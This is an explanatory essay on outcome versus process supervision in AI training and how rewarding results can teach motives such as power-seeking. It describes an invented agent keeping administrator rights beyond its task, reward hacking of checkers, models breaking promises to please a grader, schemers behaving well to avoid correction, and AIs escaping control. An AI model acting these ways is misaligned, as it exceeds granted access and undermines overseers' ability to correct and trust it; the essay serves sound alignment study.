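# Outcome supervision and process supervision: what motives an AI learns when power-seeking actions are rewarded

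## The two kinds of supervision and the problem of power-seeking actions

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of giving feedback to an AI system in training. Under outcome supervision, the feedback depends only on the final result of a task, such as whether an answer is right or a program runs. Under process supervision, the feedback depends on the steps the system takes or proposes, either in addition to the result or instead of it. Both terms became common around 2022, partly among researchers training language models to do mathematics and partly among people with a longer-term worry that an AI trained on results alone would learn to get good results by means its designers would never have allowed.

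Gaining power is the main example of such a means. Money, access and influence help with almost any task, so either kind of training can end up rewarding an AI for acquiring them. How the AI later behaves in situations the training didn't cover depends a good deal on why it acquired them, and the feedback does not contain that information.

### Power-seeking actions

A power-seeking action gains or keeps money, access, computing power, influence or freedom from correction. An action counts because of its effects, whether or not it is bad. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an essay on process supervision and a related training method, Steven Byrnes includes money gained legally and influence fairly earned. An agent that books travel has to spend money. An agent that copies a database needs permission to read it, and may sensibly lock the records until it finishes, so nobody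 can correct anything for a few minutes. Such actions become a problem when the agent gains more access than the task needs or keeps access after the task ends.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to migrate its software from old servers to a cloud provider. Halfway through, the agent needs administrator rights to move the staff accounts. It could request rights that expire after eight hours, but it takes permanent ones instead. The migration succeeds, and a month later the agent still has those rights. Taking administrator rights was legitimate because the task needed them, but it didn't need them to be permanent.

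An engineer can establish all of this from the logs and still not know the agent's motive. The agent may have expected the shorter grant to expire in the middle of a copy, or it may favour keeping access whatever the job. A motive here is whatever inside the AI makes it favour an action because of what it expects the action to bring about or to be. This definition concerns the causes of the AI's actions, not whether it is conscious. A motive is instrumental if the AI wants a thing as a means to something else, and terminal if it wants the thing for its own sake. If the agent wanted the rights only as a means to this migration, it has no further use for them once the new servers run, but if it wants access for its own sake, it will look for more.

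Byrnes describes two ends of a spectrum of ways this could go badly. At one end, an AI seeks a little power during training, nobody notices, and it does better at the task, so the reward strengthens the habit. Over many rounds, the AI becomes bolder and more skilful at seeking power. At the other end, the AI never seeks power in training but suddenly does so later, because it was planning towards a long-term goal that nobody meant to give it. It could acquire such a goal through goal misgeneralisation, which means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. Byrnes thinks process supervision addresses the gradual case but does little for the sudden one, while Holden Karnofsky, whose proposal the essay examines, is more hopeful about both.

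### Rewards and credit

Both kinds of supervision usually use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on what it tries. The system being trained is a policy, a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. An episode is one full attempt at the task, a sequence of situations and actions $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H$, and its length $H$ is the horizon. A reward is a number assigned to a step. The overseer is the person, model or program that supplies the feedback.

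After a batch of episodes the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. In most methods an action earns credit for the reward at its own step and for everything that comes later:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_H$$

If $G_t$ is higher than what the policy usually gets from that situation, the algorithm makes the action more likely next time, and if it is lower, less likely. Because later rewards count toward earlier actions, a chess program can learn to give up a queen for a win ten moves later. A policy can likewise learn to take administrator rights even if nobody rewards that action directly, as long as having the rights makes some later reward more likely.

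Outcome supervision puts the whole reward on the last step:

$$r_1 = \dots = r_{H-1} = 0, \qquad r_H = R$$

where $R$ depends only on the final result. It follows that $G_t = R$ at every step. In a successful migration the careful copying, a pointless detour and the permanent grant of rights all receive identical credit, and only comparison across many episodes can separate them. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, describe this difficulty, which goes by the name of credit assignment, as most acute in long tasks, where many combinations of actions could have led to the same result.

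Process supervision puts a reward on each step:

$$r_t = f(s_t, a_t) \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, H$$

where $f$ is the overseer's score for taking that action in that situation. Designers may add $R$ at the end as well. They also have to decide whether the scores of later steps flow back to earlier ones through $G_t$, or whether each step answers only for its own score. The formula for $r_t$ is the same either way, but the incentives are not. If credit flows back, an action that the overseer dislikes can still pay for itself by raising the scores that come after it.

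### Three practices under one name

People recommend at least three different practices under the name "process supervision", and an argument for one does not automatically apply to the others.

In mathematics research, process supervision means that a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and annotators mark each line of this text, called the chain of thought, as right or wrong. They do not see the computation behind the text. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) warns that, in its own method, the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations, and that this matters especially where a model might deceive. An annotator who reads "obtain administrator rights" in the migration plan may well mark it as right, since the step is valid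 and leads towards the goal.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022), writing for the research organisation Ought, consider the design of whole systems and place AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. At the process end, people break a long task into small parts that make sense on their own, and supervise each part directly. They compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched earlier copies succeed. They also describe an AI that advises a business. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns its decisions bring, while a process-based one imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand. An intermediate version also imitates such decisions, but uses predicted long-term returns to choose among those that look equally good.

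A migration system of this kind might have a separate component that only determines which rights a step needs and for how long, and an engineer could check each of its answers. The inner workings of each component would still be opaque, though. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts every weight to improve the performance of the whole network. They hope that small components with little memory leave less room for hidden knowledge. They also expect steady pressure toward outcome supervision, because end-to-end training on a single overall measure nearly always improves that measure, though the components gradually lose their separate meanings in the process.

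Advance approval is another method, in which an overseer scores a proposed action before anyone carries it out, and the real consequences never affect the score. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes training an AI on tasks of the form "Produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans", and rewarding it for how sensible the plan looks, not for how it turns out. Karnofsky credits the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Stuhlmüller and Byun also thank for their own idea. A later version is called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

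The shared vocabulary has misled specialists. Byrnes at first thought Karnofsky was proposing some limit on hidden computation, and learned otherwise only after a 7,000-word exchange of comments. Under Karnofsky's scheme, the AI may think for five hours without access to the internet or people, with nobody able to follow its thoughts, and then propose to send one email. The overseer judges the email, and by design its consequences don't affect that judgment. In the migration, the agent would propose the permanent grant, the overseer would score the proposal, and the score would stand whether or not the servers later came up.

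### Right answers by wrong steps

Researchers first measured how the two kinds of feedback compare in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The model wrote its solutions line by line in every version of the experiment, but the source of the feedback varied.

For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions in the collection. For the outcome-based version, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those that ended in the right number, and repeated the cycle. They then measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. Some versions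 also used a reward model, a second network trained to score solutions, either to pick the best of the 96 or to supply the reward in training.

| How the model learned | How the answer was picked | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Keeping its own solutions that ended correctly | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
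| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Keeping its own solutions that ended correctly | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Keeping its own solutions that the reward model scored highest | Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two approaches were about equally accurate on final answers, but about one in five of the outcome-trained model's correct answers relied on a faulty step, compared with one in nine for the model trained by imitation. This is an early measured case of a model reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning. Outcome supervision would have given all of these solutions full reward because it scores only the final answer.

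Annotators often disagreed, so the 19.8% figure is the midpoint of a range, from 7.9% if both raters had to object to 31.7% if one objection was enough. The faults also vary in kind. In the example that Uesato and colleagues print, which they say they chose because it was bad, the model multiplies correctly throughout and gets the right number of face masks, but one sentence has a man going out "6 face masks every day". This is more a garbled explanation than a wrong method. The model had seen only five human solutions, so there was little to make it word its steps as people do. A bad reason in this sense is a flaw in a written justification, and it does not show what caused the model to give the answer. It is therefore related to the motive problem but is not an instance of it.

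The bottom row of the table complicates the picture further, because training against a reward model that had learned only from final answers reduced trace error to 5.5%. To find out why, Uesato and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions with both sets of labels. The predictions matched the human labels on the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train the model only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step was apparently easier for the model than working out the answer, so it learned to judge steps.

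They warn against expecting the same result in other domains. In mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers tends to favour sound steps. In other work, a step that people would object to may improve the result. They give the example of an assistant that manipulates its users into reporting greater satisfaction. Taking permanent administrator rights during the migration is a similar case, because it does the migration no harm and may well help it.

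A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a stronger model, GPT-4, and a harder collection of competition problems called MATH. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as positive, negative or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. When used to choose among many candidate solutions, it selected one with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly better than a reward model trained on final answers or a simple majority vote.

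Those two reward models had learned from different data, so the team ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. The model trained on step labels again did better, at every quantity of data. Part of the gap came from the cases Uesato and colleagues had counted, in which faulty reasoning led to a correct answer. Labels based on the final answer marked these solutions as correct. When the team used a large reward model to supply outcome labels that caught the faulty reasoning, the outcome-trained model improved.

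In its public summary, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI also says that process supervision has a safety benefit because it directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. The experiment does not test this, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning. They used the step labels only to train the reward model that ranked its solutions. Their result shows that step labels produce a better reward model than outcome labels do. The study does not examine what a policy learns when it is trained with such a reward model, or for what reasons it then acts.

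### The move to automatic checking

Step labels take a lot of human work. In the DeepMind experiment, the outcome-trained model needed one to four tokens of human labelling per question, where a token is a word or part of one, and the imitator needed hundreds. When a problem has a known answer, a program can check the result instead of a person. Training has since moved toward this kind of automatic checking. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff et al., 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final result, as the dominant way to improve reasoning in language models.

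Automatic checkers can also reward correct answers that don't come from solving the problem. Helff and colleagues gave models puzzles that required finding a general rule, such as "trains with red cars go east." Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often gave up on finding the rule and listed the right label for each train instead. These lists passed because the checker tested only the labels. Models without such training, such as GPT-4.5, did not use this shortcut. To detect it, the researchers also tested each answer on a logically identical puzzle, where a real rule still holds but a list fails. When they trained models with each kind of check, the labels-only check produced the shortcut and the stricter one eliminated it.

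This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that in programming, a checker that runs only the visible tests, or accepts printed output as proof, can reward code that does not do the intended job. Similarly, a checker for the migration that tests only whether each service responds would give full marks to an agent that had kept its rights. Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on whether the company would object if it understood what the agent had done.

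### When step scores add information

It may seem obvious that a score on every step tells a learner more than one score at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions the advantage is modest. They consider a learner with a fixed record of past episodes. With process supervision the record contains every $r_t$. With outcome supervision it contains only the total, $R = r_1 + \dots + r_H$. Their method fits a set of step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then uses the fitted rewards as if they were real. For $n$ recorded episodes, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most of the order

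$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the small probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the policy under evaluation takes an action in a given situation to how often the recorded episodes contain that action there. The penalty for having only totals grows as a power of the episode's length, not exponentially.

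If many episodes pass through the same situation, errors in the fitted rewards for individual steps can show up in the episode totals. Overstating the early steps and understating the late ones could leave some totals correct, but different beginnings are followed by different endings, so errors that vary from one beginning to the next will make other totals wrong. This argument depends on situations recurring. When each token a language model writes is treated as an action, the situation includes all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that $C$ then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole episodes, which can be exponentially larger.

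Other results show that learning from outcomes can require more data than learning from step rewards, even when both measure the same thing. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that learning from total rewards increases the data needed by a factor of $H$, the number of steps, and that no algorithm can avoid this. They also consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, so that the result is the product of the step rewards rather than their sum. A software migration is somewhat like this. For such tasks, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, which is about a million for twenty steps. Chen and colleagues study learners that gather their own data by exploring. They construct a two-step task in which a learner that sees only the outcome needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with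 the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward at each step, known methods need a number that grows with the square of the number of features.

All of these theorems assume that the outcome is a function of the same step rewards that a process overseer would have reported, and this assumption matters more here than any of the exponents. It fails in the administrator rights example. Suppose the overseer would mark down the permanent grant, but the final check tests only whether the services run. The overseer's objection then never enters $R$, so no amount of outcome data can reveal it. Step scores provide information that extra outcome data can't when the overseer cares about something the result leaves out.

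Conversely, scoring every step does not always add information beyond the outcome. A popular way to score steps without human labellers is to run the policy onward many times from a given step and estimate how much that step raised the expected final reward, which is called the step's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that training on these scores leads to the same best policy as training on the outcome. Suppose the migration succeeds 90% of the time from the point where the agent chooses its rights, and 95% of the time when it takes permanent ones. Taking permanent rights then has an advantage of 0.05, so the agent immediately gets a positive score for it. This is formally process supervision, but no one has judged whether the agent should hold those rights.

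A careful human overseer could make that judgement and give the permanent grant a lower score. But the score would still apply to the grant, and it would be the same whether the agent wanted to avoid an interrupted copy or to keep the access.

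## Why one rewarded action can come from different motives

An agent that takes permanent administrator rights during a migration could have at least six motives. It may want the rights because the task needs them, and be ready to give them back afterwards. It may want the migration to succeed by any means and take whatever improves the odds. It may want the overseer's approval, or it may want reward, meaning the number that the training algorithm uses, wherever that number comes from. It may like having access for its own sake. Or it may have a long-term goal unrelated to servers and expect the rights to help with it later.

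All six motives lead to the same grant of rights, working servers and score during the migration, but to different behaviour in other situations.

| Motive | A job for which ordinary rights are enough | The job is finished and nobody is checking |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs the rights | Uses ordinary rights | Hands the rights back |
| Success by any means | Takes administrator rights if they improve the odds at all | Has no use for the rights, and no reason to return them |
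| The overseer's approval | Does what the overseer seems to prefer | Returns the rights only if the overseer might find out |
| Reward | Does whatever scores higher | Hard to predict |
| Access for its own sake | Takes administrator rights anyway | Keeps the rights and looks for more |
| A long-term goal | Takes the rights if they serve the goal and the risk of discovery is small | Keeps the rights until they are useful |

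The row for reward is the least certain. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen notes that people are often confused about how an AI that cares only about reward would act when it isn't being given any, and thinks the question is open. Such an AI might act as though it were still in training because it can't rule that out. Mallen also gives a case that would distinguish wanting reward from wanting approval. In it, a bug lets the AI overwrite the number that drives its training, even though the tests fail and the logged score stays low. An AI that wants reward in this narrow sense would use the bug, but an AI that wants the engineer to be pleased would gain nothing from it.

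An AI with a long-term goal may also pursue reward for a while to avoid correction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this instrumental rather than terminal reward-seeking. The two look alike while overseers can still change what the AI cares about. Once they no longer can, the instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep satisfying them.

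Machine learning systems have produced right outputs for wrong reasons in several well-known cases. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right through each level instead of going for the coin that earned its reward, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Neither case involves power, but in both the training data did not separate what the designers wanted from something that coincided with it.

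### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Feedback depends only on what the overseer observes.
2. Different motives can produce the same observations throughout training.
3. Such motives therefore earn the same reward.
4. So something other than reward decides which of them the AI learns.

This argument also applies to process supervision. Scoring steps can separate some motives that lead to the same result, but the six motives above can all lead to the same step.

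The first premise describes common practice, and developers could change it. They can read an AI's chain of thought and, to some extent, examine the activations inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of this kind that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, it found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A developer could in principle make reward depend on such readings, so that the same action would earn different rewards when done from different motives.

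The second premise depends on how varied the training is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how much variety it takes to separate an intended goal from a proxy, a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. In one of its simulated mazes, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then call for the same route, so training can separate the two goals only in the occasional maze where the cheese is elsewhere.

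They prove that training may not rule out the wrong goal if mazes that separate the two goals are rare. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such mazes in training, and let scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most $\alpha$ from its average score, even if it fails in every one of those mazes. Real training stops short of the best possible score by some amount $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can therefore count as fully trained. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often.

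In experiments with ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted in two of three environments until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third environment, about 1% was enough. An earlier study found that 2% was enough in the coin game.

One of the two harder environments resembles the problem of administrator rights. The mouse collects keys and uses them up opening chests, and only the chests earn reward. Most training mazes have three keys and ten chests, so every key is worth having. When the researchers tested the mouse in mazes with ten keys and three chests, a mouse with the wrong goal kept gathering more keys than it had chests to open. More keys had always been better in training, so the mouse had never learned when to stop collecting them.

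Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained the mouse on mazes chosen by a second program rather than on random ones. The program looks for mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, so if the mouse ignores the cheese, it tends to pick mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In the corner maze, every version of this method produced the right goal even when only 1% of the original supply were separating mazes. The strongest version worked in all three environments at every nonzero share they tried, but weaker versions failed when separating mazes were very rare. In the key maze, one version did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best possible score.

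The method assumes that the reward is reliable in unusual cases. For the migration agent, the company would have to include jobs in which administrator rights do not help, and the overseer would have to notice when the agent took those rights anyway and score it lower. This training could weaken any liking the agent has for access.

Training on jobs that call for restraint would do much less to remove a desire for reward. An AI that wants reward would learn which jobs those are, show restraint on them, and still want reward. Højmark and colleagues explain why adding more kinds of jobs may not help. An AI that wants reward and an AI that follows the developers' intentions can both get full marks when the grader, the program that scores the AI, rewards what the developers intend. When the grader makes a mistake, the AI that wants reward does better. So no training case favours an AI with the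 intended motive over a skilled reward-seeker unless the overseer can observe something besides behaviour.

A test outside training can still separate these motives. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a company where the grader rewards finishing the task and the leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

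The model was a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later checkpoint's behaviour therefore depended much more on which grader the documents described.

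The researchers made the grader's wishes conflict with the leaders' because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models trained to please another party inferred that it must want the same thing. A model that starts writing code the way the grader likes may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users like it too. The conflict rules out the second explanation. The method still cannot distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, because both make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader.

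The last step of the argument is sound, but it is easy to read too much into it. Equal rewards do not imply equal changes to the AI. In the simplest training algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, the weights $\theta$ change after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change, and $A$ is the advantage, or how much better the action did than usual. Reward enters only through $A$. The last factor, the gradient, gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely, and it depends on what the weights already are. Two AIs can take the same action for the same reward and change in different ways. So the something else that decides between motives includes the AI's state before the update.

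### Which motives selection favours

Mallen approaches the question from the end of training. The behavioral selection model, which Mallen introduced in earlier work, starts with a cognitive pattern, meaning some part of the AI's internal processing that influences its actions. Suppose the pattern leads the agent to take administrator rights. The model follows the consequences in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the migration, a simplified version would be

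rights obtained → servers running → check passed → high reward → pattern strengthened → pattern influences the deployed AI → further consequences of that influence

Mallen then uses the model to identify which patterns choose the actions that do most to preserve their own influence. Mallen calls these patterns fit, by analogy with evolution, and sorts the fittest into three main families according to where their goals lie in this chain.

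A fitness-seeker aims at influence over the deployed AI or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward. A schemer aims at something later in the chain, a long-term goal that this influence would serve, so it behaves well in training to survive to deployment. A kludge is a collection of goals from earlier in the chain, such as passing visible tests and pleasing the user, that together happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour. A kludge could include a liking for access if access had often helped in training.

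If each of these motives were perfectly adapted to training, they would all produce roughly the same behaviour there, so selection on behaviour couldn't determine which one the AI learns. Mallen calls the other factors that determine this "implicit priors". One may be simplicity. A single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations than a rule for one kind of task, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. A schemer also needs an extra step of reasoning, that it should seek reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If training never exercises that condition, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. These considerations are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are.

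The company wants an agent that is motivated to take the rights only when the task needs them. That motive is as fit as the others only if restraint never reduces reward. If the check gives higher scores to agents that take more than they need, a restrained agent earns less reward on those jobs. Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will emerge, partly because developers can narrow this gap. One way is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the AI during training that a behaviour the reward happens to favour is allowed, so that an AI with good motives can do it too.

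Fitness-seekers can have different goals. The familiar kind wants high reward on the current episode. Another kind wants the highest return, $G_t$, for its current action. Under outcome supervision every step has the same return, so the two kinds behave identically. Rewarding steps separately can make them behave differently and can favour the narrower goal. Mallen thinks an AI with this narrower goal might be safer, since no single action is likely to be enough to take over the world, but has little confidence in the assumption that the AI wouldn't cooperate across separate actions. MONA is one way developers might try to produce such an AI deliberately.

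A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to go on shaping the AI's behaviour and will give up reward to do so. Mallen worries that developers could produce one by accident. They might run what Mallen calls an honest test, truthfully offering an AI control of its own training in an isolated container to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about current reward should take the offer, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it, while an influence-seeker should decline. If developers keep training against AIs that take the offer, they may end up with an influence-seeker, which passes the test for a worse reason, or with a reward-seeker that has stopped believing the offer.

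Mallen acknowledges gaps in the model. It barely covers the concrete steps by which a motive first appears. It also omits the effect of an AI reflecting on its own motives, which Mallen thinks could matter more than anything in the model. Nor does it cover changes after deployment, although AIs that remember, keep learning and communicate with one another might continue to change. Mallen compares this to human culture, which accounts for many human motives that natural selection did not directly produce.

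### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner puts more weight on how a motive arises. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes an AI's thinking and need not become the thing it thinks about. His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens some of the thoughts that came before it, such as that the shop is nearby or that seeing friends will be fun. If the person wasn't thinking about reward, there is no particular reason for this learning to create a desire for it. Similarly, rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin will mostly strengthen its routines for finding rubbish and picking it up.

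Turner also argues that training for high reward need not produce an AI that wants reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people do not generally try to maximise the number of copies of their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal, reaching red things and getting reward.

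Turner and Mallen agree that reward alone does not determine which motive an AI learns, but their methods differ. Mallen asks which motives would persist once training has had time to work. Turner thinks such selection arguments are mostly useful for suggesting possible failures, and that one must then ask whether any sequence of updates would actually produce them.

The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The correction matters for the administrator rights example. If updates strengthened only the reasons behind an action, and an agent took the rights because the task needed them, the only change would be that the agent became more attentive to what tasks need.

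A small invented example shows why updates don't work that way. Let $x_T$ be 1 if the task needs administrator rights and 0 if it does not, and let $x_P$ be 1 if taking them brings power. The weights $w_T$ and $w_P$ represent how strongly the agent responds to task need and how much it likes power. The probability $p$ that it takes the rights is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_T x_T + w_P x_P$$

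where $z$ is called the logit. Suppose $w_T = 1$ and $w_P = 0.2$, so the agent mostly responds to the task. In the migration both features equal 1, which gives $z = 1.2$ and $p = 0.769$. The agent takes the rights and does better than usual, with an advantage of 1. If the learning rate is 0.5, each weight whose feature equals 1 rises by

$$0.5 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.769) \approx 0.116$$

The weights are now 1.116 and 0.316. Task need supplied five-sixths of the logit, but both weights increased by the same amount because both features were present, so the ratio between them fell from 5:1 to about 3.5:1. On a job that does not need the rights, the agent's probability of taking them anyway rose from 0.550 to 0.578, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

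As long as every training job has both features, the agent's behaviour depends only on the sum of the weights. An agent with weights of 1.2 and 0 behaves exactly like one with weights of 0 and 1.2, although the second cares only about power. Each update adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them stays at 0.8 however long training lasts. The agent's final motives therefore depend on its starting weights, which is a simple case of an implicit prior.

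One job of a different kind is enough to separate the two motives. Suppose the rights bring power but the task does not need them, so $x_T = 0$ and $x_P = 1$. The agent takes them, and the overseer penalises it with an advantage of −1. The weight on power falls by $0.5 \times (1 - 0.578) \approx 0.211$, from 0.316 to about 0.105. The weight on task need stays at 1.116 because that feature was absent, so the ratio between the weights is more than 10:1. Varied training works in this example, provided that the overseer notices that the agent took rights it did not need.

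The same arithmetic shows the error in Turner's original wording. If $w_P$ starts at 0, the liking for power plays no part in the agent's decision to take the rights. The update still raises $w_P$ to about 0.134, so reward has strengthened a motive that did not cause the action.

One objection is that an update follows the easiest route to the same output, which may be a different computation from the one that produced it. Suppose the power feature has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.1. It still adds 0.2 to the logit, so the agent's behaviour and reward are the same as in the first version. After one rewarded action, though, the feature's contribution rises to about 0.66, because a small change in its weight now has a larger effect on the output. Task need's contribution rises only to 1.116. The agent therefore learns to like power much faster than in the first version.

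Turner partly answers this in a footnote, explaining that the claim was always about how updates depend on a network's existing weights. A network probably learns more easily along lines of thought it already has. Someone who already runs from wolves and then meets a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. In the example, the agent can learn to give weight to power only because it already has a feature that detects power. Real networks have no single weight for a motive, so the example doesn't show which route learning would most easily take in them. It does support a weaker version of Turner's claim, that reward tends to strengthen whatever is active and connected to the action, whether or not it caused the action. Some experimental evidence suggests that reasons matter as well as results. Models trained only on honest solutions to coding problems still learned to cheat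 more when the reasoning behind those solutions had dwelt on passing the tests.

### Whether training would favour a desire for reward

Commenters on Turner's essay disagree about whether this process could produce an AI that wants reward. Wei Dai suggests that a curious AI might notice a number correlated with its behaviour and wonder whether to increase it. Training could then favour small changes that make the AI more inclined to answer yes. Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the idea, replies that training cannot reinforce an answer the AI never gives. Matthew Gray disagrees, arguing that if some weight already controls how much the AI pursues reward, the gradient will change it directly.

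Turner replies to Gray that simpler habits may already produce the rewarded action, so the gradient would change little. This happens in the worked example if $w_T$ starts at 5 instead of 1. The agent then takes the rights more than 99% of the time, and a successful migration raises its liking for power by only about 0.003. An agent that has thoroughly learned the intended motive before it meets any temptation would therefore be fairly well protected against learning to like power. This depends on the order in which it learns, and language models learn a great deal before reinforcement learning begins.

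Turner has since accepted that this weakens the original argument. A robot may know nothing about reward when its training starts, but a language model has read about reward, graders and AIs that cheat. It can therefore have thoughts about reward from the start, and training can strengthen them. The o3 results are consistent with this, but they do not establish the strong kind of reward-seeking that Turner doubts, in which an AI reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. The late checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish a task it believed the grader would reward.

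The type of training matters too. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the AI does not plan with a separate model of the world. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question another reader posted in response to the dispute, the writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. An obvious candidate for such an algorithm is one that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

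Paul Christiano's objection applies even within Turner's narrower setting. An AI that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so Christiano usually expects training to favor the reward-seeking policy over time. Steven Byrnes answers that an AI might come to like completing tasks early on, while task completion and reward still coincide, and later avoid experiences that would change what it likes. Christiano thinks this works only if the reward matches task completion perfectly in practice, which is rare.

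Lukas Finnveden makes the same point about small mismatches, arguing that when people rate an AI's answers, the AI can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer they will rate highest. Byrnes notes that a small advantage in reward may not decide which policy the AI learns, because other features of training, such as penalties on large weights, can favour a policy that scores slightly lower.

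Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often and how much the reward and the intended task differ during training. They differ, for example, when an AI takes administrator rights it doesn't need, the rights help with the migration, and the check doesn't cover them.

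## What rewarding results teaches when power helps to get them

When extra power raises an AI's chance of success, training on results rewards the AI for taking it. In the gradual case that Byrnes describes, these rewards lead the AI from small, unnoticed grabs for power to bolder ones. Each reward makes the action more common, which gives training more chances to refine it. Byrnes fears that this ends with an AI able and inclined to escape control.

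This loop needs only an action that helps and a score that doesn't depend on how the result was achieved. The AI doesn't need a plan or a long-term goal. An overseer who caught and penalised every small grab for power would stop the loop. In Byrnes's harder case, an AI with a long-term goal waits until it is deployed to seek power, so the same overseer would find nothing to penalise during training.

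### An advantage of eighteen points

Suppose the migration agent succeeds 80% of the time when it takes more access than it needs and 60% of the time when it doesn't, and that it takes the extra access in 10% of attempts. Its average success is

$$0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 0.60 = 0.62$$

Taking the access therefore has an advantage of 18 percentage points over the average, and holding back has an advantage of −2 points. Training makes taking the access more likely and holding back less likely, although no one has judged the access itself, because the final check tests only whether the servers run.

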